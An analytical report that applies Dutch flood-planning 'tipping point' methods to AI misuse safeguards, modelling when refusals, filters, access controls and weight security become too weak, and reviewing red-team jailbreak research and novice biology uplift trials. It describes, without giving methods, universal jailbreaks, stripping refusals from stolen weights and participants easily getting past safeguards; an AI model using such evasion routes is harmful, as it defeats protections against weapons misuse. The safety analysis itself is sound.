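# Capability levels at which AI misuse safeguards stop being adequate

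## Where does the idea of a tipping point for a safeguard come from?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Developers design safeguards for the models they have. As models grow more capable, the same safeguard can become too weak, because a more capable model could do more damage if misused and because the people trying to get past the safeguard have better AI to help them. A safeguard's tipping point is the capability level at which it no longer keeps the risk of misuse within a stated limit. Finding that level is a separate task from predicting the year in which models will reach it. The term comes from the work of Dutch water managers, who learned to separate these two tasks when they asked how much sea-level rise their flood defences and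 freshwater supply could take.

### The safeguards in question

Refusals and filters work on single requests. In refusal training, a developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. The model should refuse to help with a nerve agent, for example, but still answer a question about aspirin. A filter, or classifier, is a separate system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and can cut off an answer partway through. With either safeguard, the public can still use the model, but not all of its abilities. Either can fail on one request and work on the next thousand, so the useful measure is how much skill, time or money a person needs to get past it, rather than whether it works.

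Access controls limit a model, or a tool built on it, to users the developer has approved or identified. For example, a security company may get a version that helps find software flaws, while an anonymous user does not. These controls depend on the developer being able to tell legitimate applicants from dangerous ones, and on approved users not sharing their accounts.

Weight security covers everything that keeps a copy of a model's weights from leaving the building or the network, from vetted staff to isolated machines. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that make up the model. If weight security fails, the model's other safeguards fail too, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model privately, without the developer's filters and account checks, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests.

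Some developers publish a model's weights on purpose, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Security against theft and vetting of users then no longer restrict access to these open-weight models, and a filter operates only if the person running the model installs one. Open-weight models also weaken the safeguards of closed ones, since refusing a request does little to prevent misuse when the user can get the same help from an equally capable open model.

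### Starting from the objective

In a conventional climate study, researchers take several projections of future warming, work out how each would affect rivers and coasts, and then ask what policy would cope. This causes problems when the projections change. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) describes how a new generation of climate scenarios forced officials in the Netherlands to revise regulations and existing adaptation plans. Planners wanted a method that depended less on any one set of scenarios.

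Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, started with the Netherlands' existing strategies for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour, and asked whether each would keep working and for how long. They defined an adaptation tipping point as the magnitude of change at which the current strategy can no longer meet its objectives and the country needs a different one.

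In Dutch freshwater policy, for example, the analyst starts with the objective of keeping the supply of fresh water in balance with demand. To find the sea level at which the policy fails, the analyst needs a measurable indicator of that objective, such as how often the country runs short of water, and a critical value for it. *The Impact of Extreme Sea Level Rise on the National Strategies* (2025), a modelling study from the Dutch water agency Rijkswaterstaat and Delft University of Technology, gives the policy ambition as actual shortages no more than once in 20 years. The analyst can then raise the sea level in a model, along with the droughts and low river flows that go with a warmer climate, until shortages come more often than that. The sea level at which this happens is the tipping point. Only the last step needs scenarios. The analyst reads off from each one the year in which the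 sea reaches that level, which gives a range of dates.

New projections change the dates but not the level. A planner who distrusts every projection can still use the first four steps. Kwadijk and colleagues also found that policy makers accepted uncertainty more readily when it was expressed as how long a strategy would remain effective.

An adaptation tipping point need not involve abrupt change, and the dike may look exactly as it did the year before. The term can mislead because climate scientists use "tipping point" for abrupt, self-sustaining change in nature, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. *Beantwoording kennisvragen Deltacommissie* (2008), a set of answers that the agency Rijkswaterstaat and the Dutch research institute Deltares wrote for a government committee on the future of the coast, defines adaptation tipping points broadly. A strategy reaches one when people judge it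 unaffordable, when it requires measures that society will not accept, or when it runs into limits of space or technology. The first two conditions are judgements, which can shift without any change in the sea.

The same holds for the objective. Dutch policy sets a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of the country's main flood defences, so an analyst can look up the critical value. For an AI safeguard, someone has to set that value first.

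### What fails first

The best-known finding of the 2010 study by Kwadijk and colleagues is that climate change and sea-level rise were more likely to threaten the freshwater supply in the western Netherlands than to cause flooding. Salt would become a problem before flooding did, even though the country associates the rising sea with floods.

The 2008 answers explain the mechanism. Salt water pushes inland along the Nieuwe Waterweg, the open channel that connects Rotterdam to the North Sea, and it pushes further when the sea is higher and the rivers are lower. Supplying farms and nature areas with fresh water then becomes unworkable more and more often, with the greenhouses of the Westland and the tree nurseries around Boskoop among the first to suffer. During dry summers most of the country's fresh water already goes to holding back the salt in that one channel, so a shortage there reopens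 the question of how the whole country divides its water. Rijkswaterstaat and Deltares sorted the main strategies by when each would reach its limit:

| Strategy in 2008 | What undermines it | Expected tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Nature policy aimed at preserving the species of around 1900 | Warmer water suits different species | Already passed in some waters |
| Freshwater supply in the southwest | Salt intrusion from a higher sea and lower rivers | Around 2050 |
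| Draining Lake IJssel into the sea by gravity | Higher sea level and larger river flows | Around 2050 |
| Protecting the Rotterdam area with one storm surge barrier and wider rivers | Higher sea level and larger river flows | 2100 or later |
| Adding sand to the coast and strengthening dikes | Nothing foreseen | None before 2200 |

The strategy in the first row differs from the others because it failed through the way its objective was written. The Rhine averaged 11 degrees Celsius at the German border in 1900 and will probably reach 16 to 18 degrees by 2100. A policy that measures success by the species that lived there in 1900 cannot succeed in a river that warms this much, however well managers run it.

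In another case from the same answers, the adequacy of Dutch flood defences depends partly on decisions in Germany. Once widened, Dutch rivers can carry a Rhine flood of 18,000 cubic metres per second safely to the sea. The most that could arrive by 2100 is 17,500, because the German stretch of the river overflows above that. If Germany raised its dikes on a large scale, more water would reach the border, and the Dutch defences might fall below their required standard even if nothing changed on the Dutch side.

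### One sea level, several dates

Lake IJssel, the large freshwater lake in the middle of the country, is an example. A dam separates it from the Wadden Sea. At low tide, surplus river and rain water drains by gravity through sluices, but as the sea rises, there is less time in each tide for the water to drain. Rijkswaterstaat and Deltares judged that gravity drainage, with enlarged sluices, remains the most cost-efficient choice up to 0.5 metres of sea-level rise. Beyond that, the options are to let the lake rise with the sea, install large pumps, or open the lake to the sea. The critical level, based on cost, is therefore about half a metre.

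The 2025 study gives two timelines for sea level rise from the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute. The sea rises 0.5 metres by 2100 with low greenhouse gas emissions and 1.0 metre with high emissions. Both figures are at the upper end of the likely range for their emissions, so the sea could reach these levels later.

Gravity drainage reaches its limit in 2100 on the low timeline and decades earlier on the high one. A rough estimate of how much earlier assumes that the rise starts from zero in 2000 and follows a smooth curve. If L is the rise by 2100 and c is the critical level, the sea reaches c in the year 2000 + 100 × (c/L)^(1/p), where p is 1 for a steady rise and 2 for one that grows with the square of time. The table adds a second critical level, 0.6 metres, for the case where engineers find another 10 centimetres of margin.

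| Critical level | Low emissions, steady | Low emissions, accelerating | High emissions, steady | High emissions, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2100 | 2100 | 2050 | 2071 |
| 0.6 m | 2120 | 2110 | 2060 | 2077 |

The same lake with the same sluices could reach its tipping point anywhere between 2050 and 2100, depending on how fast the sea rises. The extra 10 centimetres delays the tipping point by 10 to 20 years if the sea rises slowly, but by only about 7 to 10 years if it rises fast. Strengthening a defence by a fixed amount therefore adds less time when the threat grows faster.

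The range widens for higher levels. According to *The Impact of Extreme Sea Level Rise on the National Strategies*, a rise of more than 2 metres could come within 150 to 300 years in the worst case and may not come before 2300 in the best case. Because of this uncertainty, its modellers first tested fixed levels of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 metres without considering when the sea would reach them.

The answer for flood protection is very different from the one for freshwater. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* restates the conclusion of Klijn and colleagues that the Netherlands could keep its present policy of embankments and coastal sand for at least several centuries, provided the sea rises no faster than 1.5 metres per century. This limit is on the speed of the rise, whereas the limit for Lake IJssel is on height. The difference is probably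 because crews add sand and raise dikes as the sea rises, so the policy works as long as they can keep pace.

The newer modelling mostly supports this. It shows that the country can maintain its current degree of flood protection, technically and financially, for up to 3 metres of sea level rise. The difficulties listed are practical: bigger dikes need room in crowded towns, wind farms and shipping compete for the parts of the North Sea that supply the sand, and unexploded munitions lie in the seabed. A faster rise could still make this unworkable. The outlook for freshwater is worse, because flushing salt out of low-lying land will increasingly compete with other uses of river water. This is the same order that Kwadijk and colleagues found fifteen years earlier.

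Klijn and colleagues also concluded that a policy that can last for centuries may still be worth replacing now, because an alternative might do better at lower cost and with more side benefits. The tipping point gives the latest moment to change policy, and deciding whether an earlier change would be worthwhile requires a separate calculation.

### Sell-by dates and pathways

Once planners know where a strategy stops working, the next step is to look for its successor, which will have its own tipping point. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned this into a planning method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They call the timing of an action's tipping point its "sell-by date" and stress that it depends on the scenario.

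To estimate when a tipping point will come, analysts usually run a computer model through many year-by-year scenarios and note when the action stops meeting its target in each. They can then summarise the spread of dates by its median or quartiles. Haasnoot and colleagues accept a rough estimate, such as a tipping point that comes within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

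The planner then draws a diagram like a metro map, in which each action is a line running from left to right through time. Each line ends in a terminal at the action's tipping point, and transfer stations show where the planner can switch to another action. Any continuous route across the map is a pathway, and all pathways meet the same minimum standard of performance.

The 2013 paper works through an invented case in which the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years and four replacements are available. Actions A and D hold for the full hundred years in every scenario. Action B lasts about five years, after which the planner has to switch again. Action C also lasts a hundred years, except in one scenario, where it fails and the planner must switch to one of the others. The map shows nine possible pathways, and a scorecard beside it compares their costs and side effects.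 B is a poor purchase unless it is very cheap, and C is a good choice only if the scenario in which it fails is unlikely, but a planner who compared only how the four actions perform today would miss both points.

Someone has to track where the world is on such a map. For this, the method takes two ideas from an older approach to adaptive planning. A signpost is a piece of information worth tracking, and a trigger is the value of a signpost at which a prepared action should start. The trigger has to come before the tipping point because a new barrier takes years to build. Lead time matters just as much when replacing an AI safeguard.

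### Objections and a decade of use

Haasnoot and colleagues concede in the 2013 paper that it is hard to show whether this planning method leads to better decisions. They cite an older argument that no short-term test can prove a planning method works, and that watching one plan for years proves little without a rival plan running in parallel. That comparison can't be run in the Rhine delta, so they tried the method on a simplified version of a real Dutch decision about the delta and described the result as a first source of evidence.

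By 2024 there was far more evidence to review. Haasnoot and colleagues collected 1,442 papers that cited at least one of three founding works and read 238 in depth. The method was applied most often in coastal management, with 50 papers, followed by agriculture and forestry with 36. It had also entered official guidance, including New Zealand's coastal guidance and the Asian Development Bank's. Three of the four reviewers had helped create or spread the method, and they drew partly on their own experience, so their favourable view of its usefulness deserves some caution.

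Actual use is less common than the number of papers suggests. Of the 238 papers, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of those involved people with a stake in the outcome. The reviewers warn that even this involvement did not necessarily produce a plan. They also cite a separate assessment of coastal adaptation in 61 regions, which found some evidence of pathway-like planning in eight, mostly rich ones. There were few applications in Africa and South America.

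Researchers also disagree about what a pathway study is. An earlier review by Werners and colleagues, which the 2024 paper summarises, sorted 19 case studies into three clusters. The first was built around performance thresholds, like the Dutch work. The second aimed at transforming the whole system, and the third concentrated on institutions and on bringing many parties together. The critical value that makes a tipping point precise is not central to the second and third clusters.

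Some critics argue that thinking in thresholds encourages small steps, because planners patch the present strategy each time it nears a limit and never ask whether to replace it. Haasnoot and colleagues answer that this depends on how demanding the analyst's test is. An analyst who tests a strategy against half a metre of sea-level rise will propose higher dikes, but one who tests it against several metres, or over a much longer period, can find that no extension of the present strategy will work.

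The reviewers treat complexity as the central difficulty. The early Dutch studies involved a national government, a limited number of strategies, and standards already set in policy. Later studies had to handle several hazards at once and many actors, each with their own measures and view of what counts as failure. Where law or policy sets the standard, analysts can take the critical value from it. Elsewhere they have to get it from the people affected, who may disagree about the goal itself. The same sea level can then be past the tipping point for one group and well short of it for another.

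## What has to be specified before an AI safeguard can have a tipping point?

Dutch analysts could calculate a tipping point once they had a sea level to vary and a standard to test the result against. An analyst has to specify more for an AI safeguard. More than one capability matters, because people choose whether to attempt misuse and use AI to get past safeguards. The analyst also has to name the harm, the kind of attacker, the tolerated risk and the version of the safeguard.

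### The definition

Required strength, R(c), is how hard a safeguard must be to defeat for the risk of misuse to stay within the stated limit. It rises with c, the capability of the protected model, because a person who defeats the safeguard of a more capable model can do more harm.

Safeguard strength, written S(a), is how hard the safeguard is to defeat in fact. It depends on a, the capability of the AI that attackers can use, and falls as a rises because better AI does more of the attackers' work. The safeguard is adequate while

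S(a) ≥ R(c)

and its tipping point is the lowest capability level at which this fails. Both sides need the same unit, such as hours of expert work. Suppose a safeguard takes 500 hours to defeat and the limit requires 200. It becomes inadequate if a more capable model pushes the requirement above 500, if better attack tools bring the 500 below 200, or if both figures move and cross somewhere in between.

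The analyst has to say which capabilities are changing, the protected model's (c), the attackers' AI's (a), or both. For a model already in use, c is fixed and the tipping point is a level of a. To find out whether the present filter will be adequate for the next model, a developer can treat a as fixed and look for a level of c. Over a longer period, the analyst can assume that a trails c by a constant gap g. The safeguard then fails at the lowest c for which S(c − g) is less than R(c). As c rises, S(c − g) falls and R(c) rises, so they cross at most once, and a safeguard that has failed stays inadequate until someone changes it.

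This is a simplification for refusals. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that more capable models are better attackers, but that their success drops sharply once the target model is more capable than they are. The strength of refusals then depends on c as well as a. If the gap between attacker and target stayed constant, strength would stay roughly level instead of falling, and the tipping point would come later, when the required strength rose above it.

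### Where required strength comes from

No test measures R(c) directly. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, provide a way to get from the effort of defeating a safeguard to a level of risk. They compare a world without the AI model, a world with the model unprotected, and a world with the model protected. In each, the expected damage per year is

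N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where N is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. An unprotected model raises p(t), because an attacker gets further in the same time. A safeguard uses up some of that time again:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

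Here r is the number of harmful requests the model has answered, Q is how many an attacker would make per day without a safeguard, and E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguard. For example, an attacker might need 60 answers and make two requests a day, which takes 30 days without a safeguard. If getting past the safeguard takes another 50 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 80 days, and many attackers would give up before then. To estimate E(r), the developer pays a red team to attack the safeguard and records how long its members take to get past it.

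Clymer and colleagues calculate risk from measured effort and then compare it with a limit. The same equations can be used in reverse to find the required safeguard strength, which is the smallest E(r) that keeps the risk the model adds within the limit. A more capable model gives attackers a better chance of success in the same number of days, so the safeguard has to take up more of their time.

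Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who work on an attempt for more than two weeks, and it is hard to apply where a few answers can cause serious harm. E(r) is also a curve rather than a single number. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, an input method that gets past the safeguards across many harmful requests, each further answer takes almost no effort. Any single figure for a safeguard's strength therefore needs to be tied to a specific task.

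*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contains the published rule closest to the definition. The rule links the tolerated risk, a measured level of capability and a measured level of protection, so that any two determine the third. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a certain grade of information security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% per year.

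Solving this rule for protection gives the required strength of the safeguards, and solving it for capability gives a tipping point. Campos and colleagues think developers will mostly be solving for capability. Few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so protection tends to be fixed and capability is what a developer can vary.

Their framework treats the attackers' AI only as one of several outside signals to monitor. That AI needs its own symbol, because a safeguard can become inadequate while the protected model stays the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new attack methods or better supporting software can call for new safeguards even if the model's capability is constant.

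### Three capabilities

"AI has become more capable" can refer to three different things, and each affects a safeguard differently.

| Symbol | Whose capability | Effect when it rises | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | The protected model | Required strength rises | Its developer |
| a | The AI that attackers use to get past the safeguard | Safeguard strength falls | Mostly other developers |
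| o | The best model available without any safeguard | Attackers have less need of the protected model | Whoever publishes or leaks such models |

The same open-weight model can count towards both a and o, because it might help someone get past another model's filter and might also answer the dangerous question itself. Attackers can use anything that is freely available, so a is at least as high as o, and it is higher if they can also use a closed model whose safeguards don't detect what they are doing.

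A developer has some control over c because it can hold back a model. The other two rise whatever that developer does, partly because training gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

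How o enters the calculation depends on the baseline, which is the situation the analyst compares the risk with. Suppose an open model can do everything the protected model can. Compared with a world that already contains the open model, the protected model adds no risk, so the required strength of its filter is zero. If the analyst instead compares the total risk with a world that has neither model, the risk may exceed the limit however good the filter is, because attackers can use the open model. A tipping point is therefore hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated.

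Some developers set a baseline when they define dangerous capabilities. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an example baseline for help with novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023.

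A fixed baseline keeps the requirement from falling each time a competitor releases a poorly protected model. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

### One safeguard, several tipping points

An AI safeguard has a separate tipping point for each harm, just as Dutch freshwater supply and flood protection reach their limits at different sea levels. This is because the model's capability and the safeguard's strength both vary between harms. A model may be much better at hacking than at biology, and a filter may have had much more training on one subject than on the other. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested two successive versions of xAI's Grok. They found universal jailbreaks for biology in the older version but not in the newer one,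 which was no better protected than the older version in the other four areas.

The class of attacker matters as well. A novice gains a lot from a capable model but may give up after a few weeks, while a well-funded team needs less help and can pay specialists to work on the safeguard for months. Either could be the first to push the risk past the limit, so the analyst has to estimate the risk from both. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses five tiers of attacker for cyberattacks alone, from unskilled criminals to operators at the level of a nation state.

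The limit also has to be specified. A stricter limit raises the required strength, which lowers the capability level at which the tipping point occurs. With three harms, three classes of attacker and two candidate limits, a single filter has 18 tipping points. If a given limit has to hold for every harm and class of attacker, the filter has to change at the lowest of the nine tipping points for that limit.

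The limits may also depend on each other. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerated risk as a budget that a developer divides among dangers. If the developer allots more to cyberattacks, perhaps because customers want a model that is good at coding, less remains for biology. The tipping point for biology then comes earlier, even though neither the model nor the filter has changed.

### Capability thresholds are something else

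Most large developers have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A tipping point is the level at which the present safeguards fail. Like the trigger in the Dutch planning method, a threshold has to be reached before the tipping point, early enough to leave time to build and install the replacement safeguards. This minimum interval is called the lead time.

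For AI, a safeguard can become inadequate before the model reaches the developer's capability threshold. Developers usually define a threshold by what a model could help someone do, such as make a known biological weapon with basic scientific training. This definition doesn't account for how strong the existing filter is. If the filter's tipping point lies below the threshold, a developer can follow its own framework exactly and still run a model with an inadequate safeguard.

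A threshold of this kind also refers only to c. Once a model is in use, its position relative to the threshold barely changes, but the attackers' AI keeps improving, so S(a) keeps falling. The stronger safeguards that a developer installs at a threshold have their own tipping points, which may be far below the next threshold.

Thresholds have also proved hard to locate. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, called pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could give a better answer, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anyone calculating a tipping point has the same difficulty measuring c, and must also measure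 the safeguard and the attackers' AI.

### Does the comparison with water hold?

Attackers search for weaknesses in a safeguard and tell each other what they find. The definition accounts for much of this, because red teams also search for weaknesses when they measure S(a). But a safeguard's strength also depends on how long people have been searching. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a safeguard can lose most of its strength in a day without a change in any model. A tipping point is therefore an upper limit on the capability level at which a safeguard fails, and a lucky discovery can defeat the safeguard much earlier.

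This is the most serious difference between the two cases, though it may leave some time to react. In a simulation with example settings, Clymer and colleagues found that risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

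AI capability can't be measured with a single number the way sea level can. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at turning software flaws into working attacks, with a less clear lead at finding the flaws. Results also depend on how much computing a model may use. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, models got up to 59% further when testers let them process 100 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 10 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that an ability of little concern on its own can become dangerous when combined with another.

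The practical answer is to choose one measure for each harm and fix the computing budget. The simulated attack can be the measure for cyberattacks because it covers an intrusion from beginning to end. Dutch modellers simplified in a similar way when they made droughts and low river flows worsen as the sea level rose. If no single measure is good enough, the tipping point becomes a boundary made up of combinations of abilities, which is harder to use but still well defined.

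A third objection is that the law mostly sets no limit on misuse risk comparable to the Dutch standard for floods. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but neither sets a yearly probability that developers must stay below. California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for missing an industry-wide standard.

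The frameworks do little to define how much risk is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them, and every one got less than 25% on this criterion. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit, as in American aviation, where the permitted rate of catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

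If there is no official limit, an analyst can calculate the tipping point for several possible limits and publish the results side by side. This also makes changes to the limit visible. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a guide to climate adaptation, describes adjusting the objective as an often overlooked strategy. Doing so is sometimes sensible, but a developer under commercial pressure could also do it to keep an inadequate safeguard in use.

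A tipping point has to be calculated for a fixed version of the safeguard, and recalculated for each later version. Developers upgrade AI safeguards far more often than engineers raise dikes. In an example by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

For a safeguard under constant repair, a limit on how fast conditions change may be more useful than a fixed level, just as the Dutch policy of adding sand and raising dikes has a limit on how fast the sea can rise. A filter remains adequate as long as repairs strengthen it faster than new jailbreaks and better attack tools weaken it, and the net gain keeps up with the rising requirement.

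Finally, models improve in jumps, unlike the sea, which rises by millimetres per year. In results collected by Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack and never finished it in ten tries. Two months later, GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in six of ten. If a safeguard's tipping point lay between those releases, the safeguard went from adequate to inadequate in one step, and its developer had no chance to see the tipping point approaching.

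Because of these jumps, the analyst can usually give only a range, from the last level at which the safeguard passed to the first at which it failed. Small samples widen the range, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. But a developer can test a model before release and hold it back if the safeguard is too weak, an option that water managers do not have with the sea.

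### Has anyone calculated one?

No one appears to have published a tipping-point calculation for an AI safeguard, although several studies contain parts of one. Anterola and colleagues come closest. They estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success for each kind of attack, then adding up the results. They scale the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's service and lower when access is restricted.

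For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they find that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion per year. This is the required strength of a safeguard against one harm at one capability level. To find a tipping point, someone would have to repeat the calculation at other levels and compare the results with how much a real access control reduces exposure, which they say is still an open question.

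The 1.5% is also very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for many of the inputs, and the result depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion per year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm is proportional to that cost, this range alone would put the required exposure between about 0.75% and 7.5%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from SaferAI, covers more capability levels. Its nine models of cyberattacks estimate how much AI helps attackers as a function of the AI's benchmark scores. Human experts and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates. This is the information needed to work out how R(c) changes with c. For the other side of the inequality, Panfilov and colleagues measured how attack success changes with the attacker's capability, but they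 set no tolerated risk to judge it against.

These parts cannot yet be combined, because each study uses a different unit. Panfilov and colleagues report success rates, Clymer and colleagues measure the time spent on evasion, and Anterola and colleagues use a share of public exposure. Until someone measures one safeguard in the same unit as its requirement, at several capability levels, any estimate of its tipping point will depend partly on expert judgement.

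## How much protection does a model need as it becomes more capable?

How much protection a model needs depends on its uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A filter that is easy to bypass hardly matters if the model provides a would-be attacker with little more information than a library does, but the same filter may be far too weak for a model that can guide a beginner through the work. Researchers have measured uplift in trials with volunteers, and the leading developers tie their safeguards to it, though not through a formula.

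### From uplift to required strength

Suppose an attempt succeeds with chance p without the model and u × p with the unprotected model, so that u is the uplift ratio. A safeguard removes some share b of the extra chance, because some attackers give up and others lose time. With N attempts per year and damage D per success, the model adds yearly harm of

N × D × p × (u − 1) × (1 − b)

Attackers would cause harm of N × D × p without the model. If the limit allows the model to add a fraction T of that, the safeguard has to remove at least

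b = 1 − T/(u − 1)

of the uplift. When u − 1 is smaller than T, the model needs no safeguard. The table shows the result for a loose limit, under which the model may add half as much harm again (T = 0.5), and a strict one, under which it may add a tenth (T = 0.1). Both limits are invented.

| Uplift ratio | Uplift to remove, loose limit | Uplift to remove, strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 75% |
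| 2.6 | 69% | 94% |
| 6 | 90% | 98% |
| 11 | 95% | 99% |

A filter that removes 90% of the uplift reaches its tipping point at a ratio of 6 under the loose limit and 2 under the strict one. Between ratios of 2.6 and 11, the share of the uplift that a filter may let through falls from about 6% to 1%, although the bottom of the last column looks almost flat.

A more capable model may also lead more people to attempt misuse, which raises the number of attempts (N), and make worse attacks possible, which raises the damage (D). If the limit is a fixed amount of harm, each doubling of N or D halves the share of attempts that the safeguard can be allowed to let through.

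### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use legitimate tasks that need similar skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

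The trial randomly gave 76 participants access to only the internet and 77 access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring u for an unprotected model.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 participants in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards and estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

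That interval is wide enough to affect whether a model needs a safeguard. Under the loose limit in the table, a model with a ratio of 1.4 needs no protection, while one with a ratio of 2.6 needs a filter that removes 69% of the uplift. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show whether the model needs a filter.

The AI group also made more partial progress. It had a higher success rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The AI group fell behind only in completing the DNA assembly task.

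Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task, and 56 of them requested the right ones by the original study's count. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle.

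However, the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another 4 used the wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. This left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, 12 of whom (41%) succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had worked from a sound plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably too high, since the people who arrived at a sound plan may have been more skilled, and DNA assembly is only one of the three core tasks. But it suggests that the low uplift of 2025 was partly due to errors that developers have since fixed.

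### A fourfold gain at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. The tasks were dual-use, meaning they involved knowledge useful for both legitimate research and weapons, and participants did all the work on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, some with AI and some without, switching between the two. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

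Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues had results from experts without AI on four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may understate what experts can do. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

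Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. This is a weak test of the safeguards, because the participants were answering set questions and had no harmful purpose to detect. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter protections, so the figure mostly describes other models. Still, the safeguards reduced the uplift on these tasks only slightly, and without them the ratio could only have been higher.

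### How both results can be true

The models in the two studies were similar, so the difference has to come mainly from the tasks. Answering a written question takes one correct answer, while making a virus takes a long series of steps, and the chance of finishing depends heavily on the step that goes worst. Better answers help little if a person keeps contaminating the cells, or if the model gives good advice on nine steps and bad advice on the tenth, and a novice usually can't tell which advice is bad.

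The laboratory trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 needed modest protection at most against complete beginners, unless the limit was strict. People with laboratory training but no specialist knowledge are closer to the situation that Zhang and colleagues tested, and probably gained more from the models. A developer who set the required protection from the beginners' trial alone could therefore underestimate the risk from people with laboratory experience.

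Putting 4.16 straight into the formula would be a mistake, because the formula uses the chance of completing a weapon and 4.16 is based on accuracy on questions. The ratio of 1.4 is based on finished laboratory work, which is closer to completing a weapon but still not the same.

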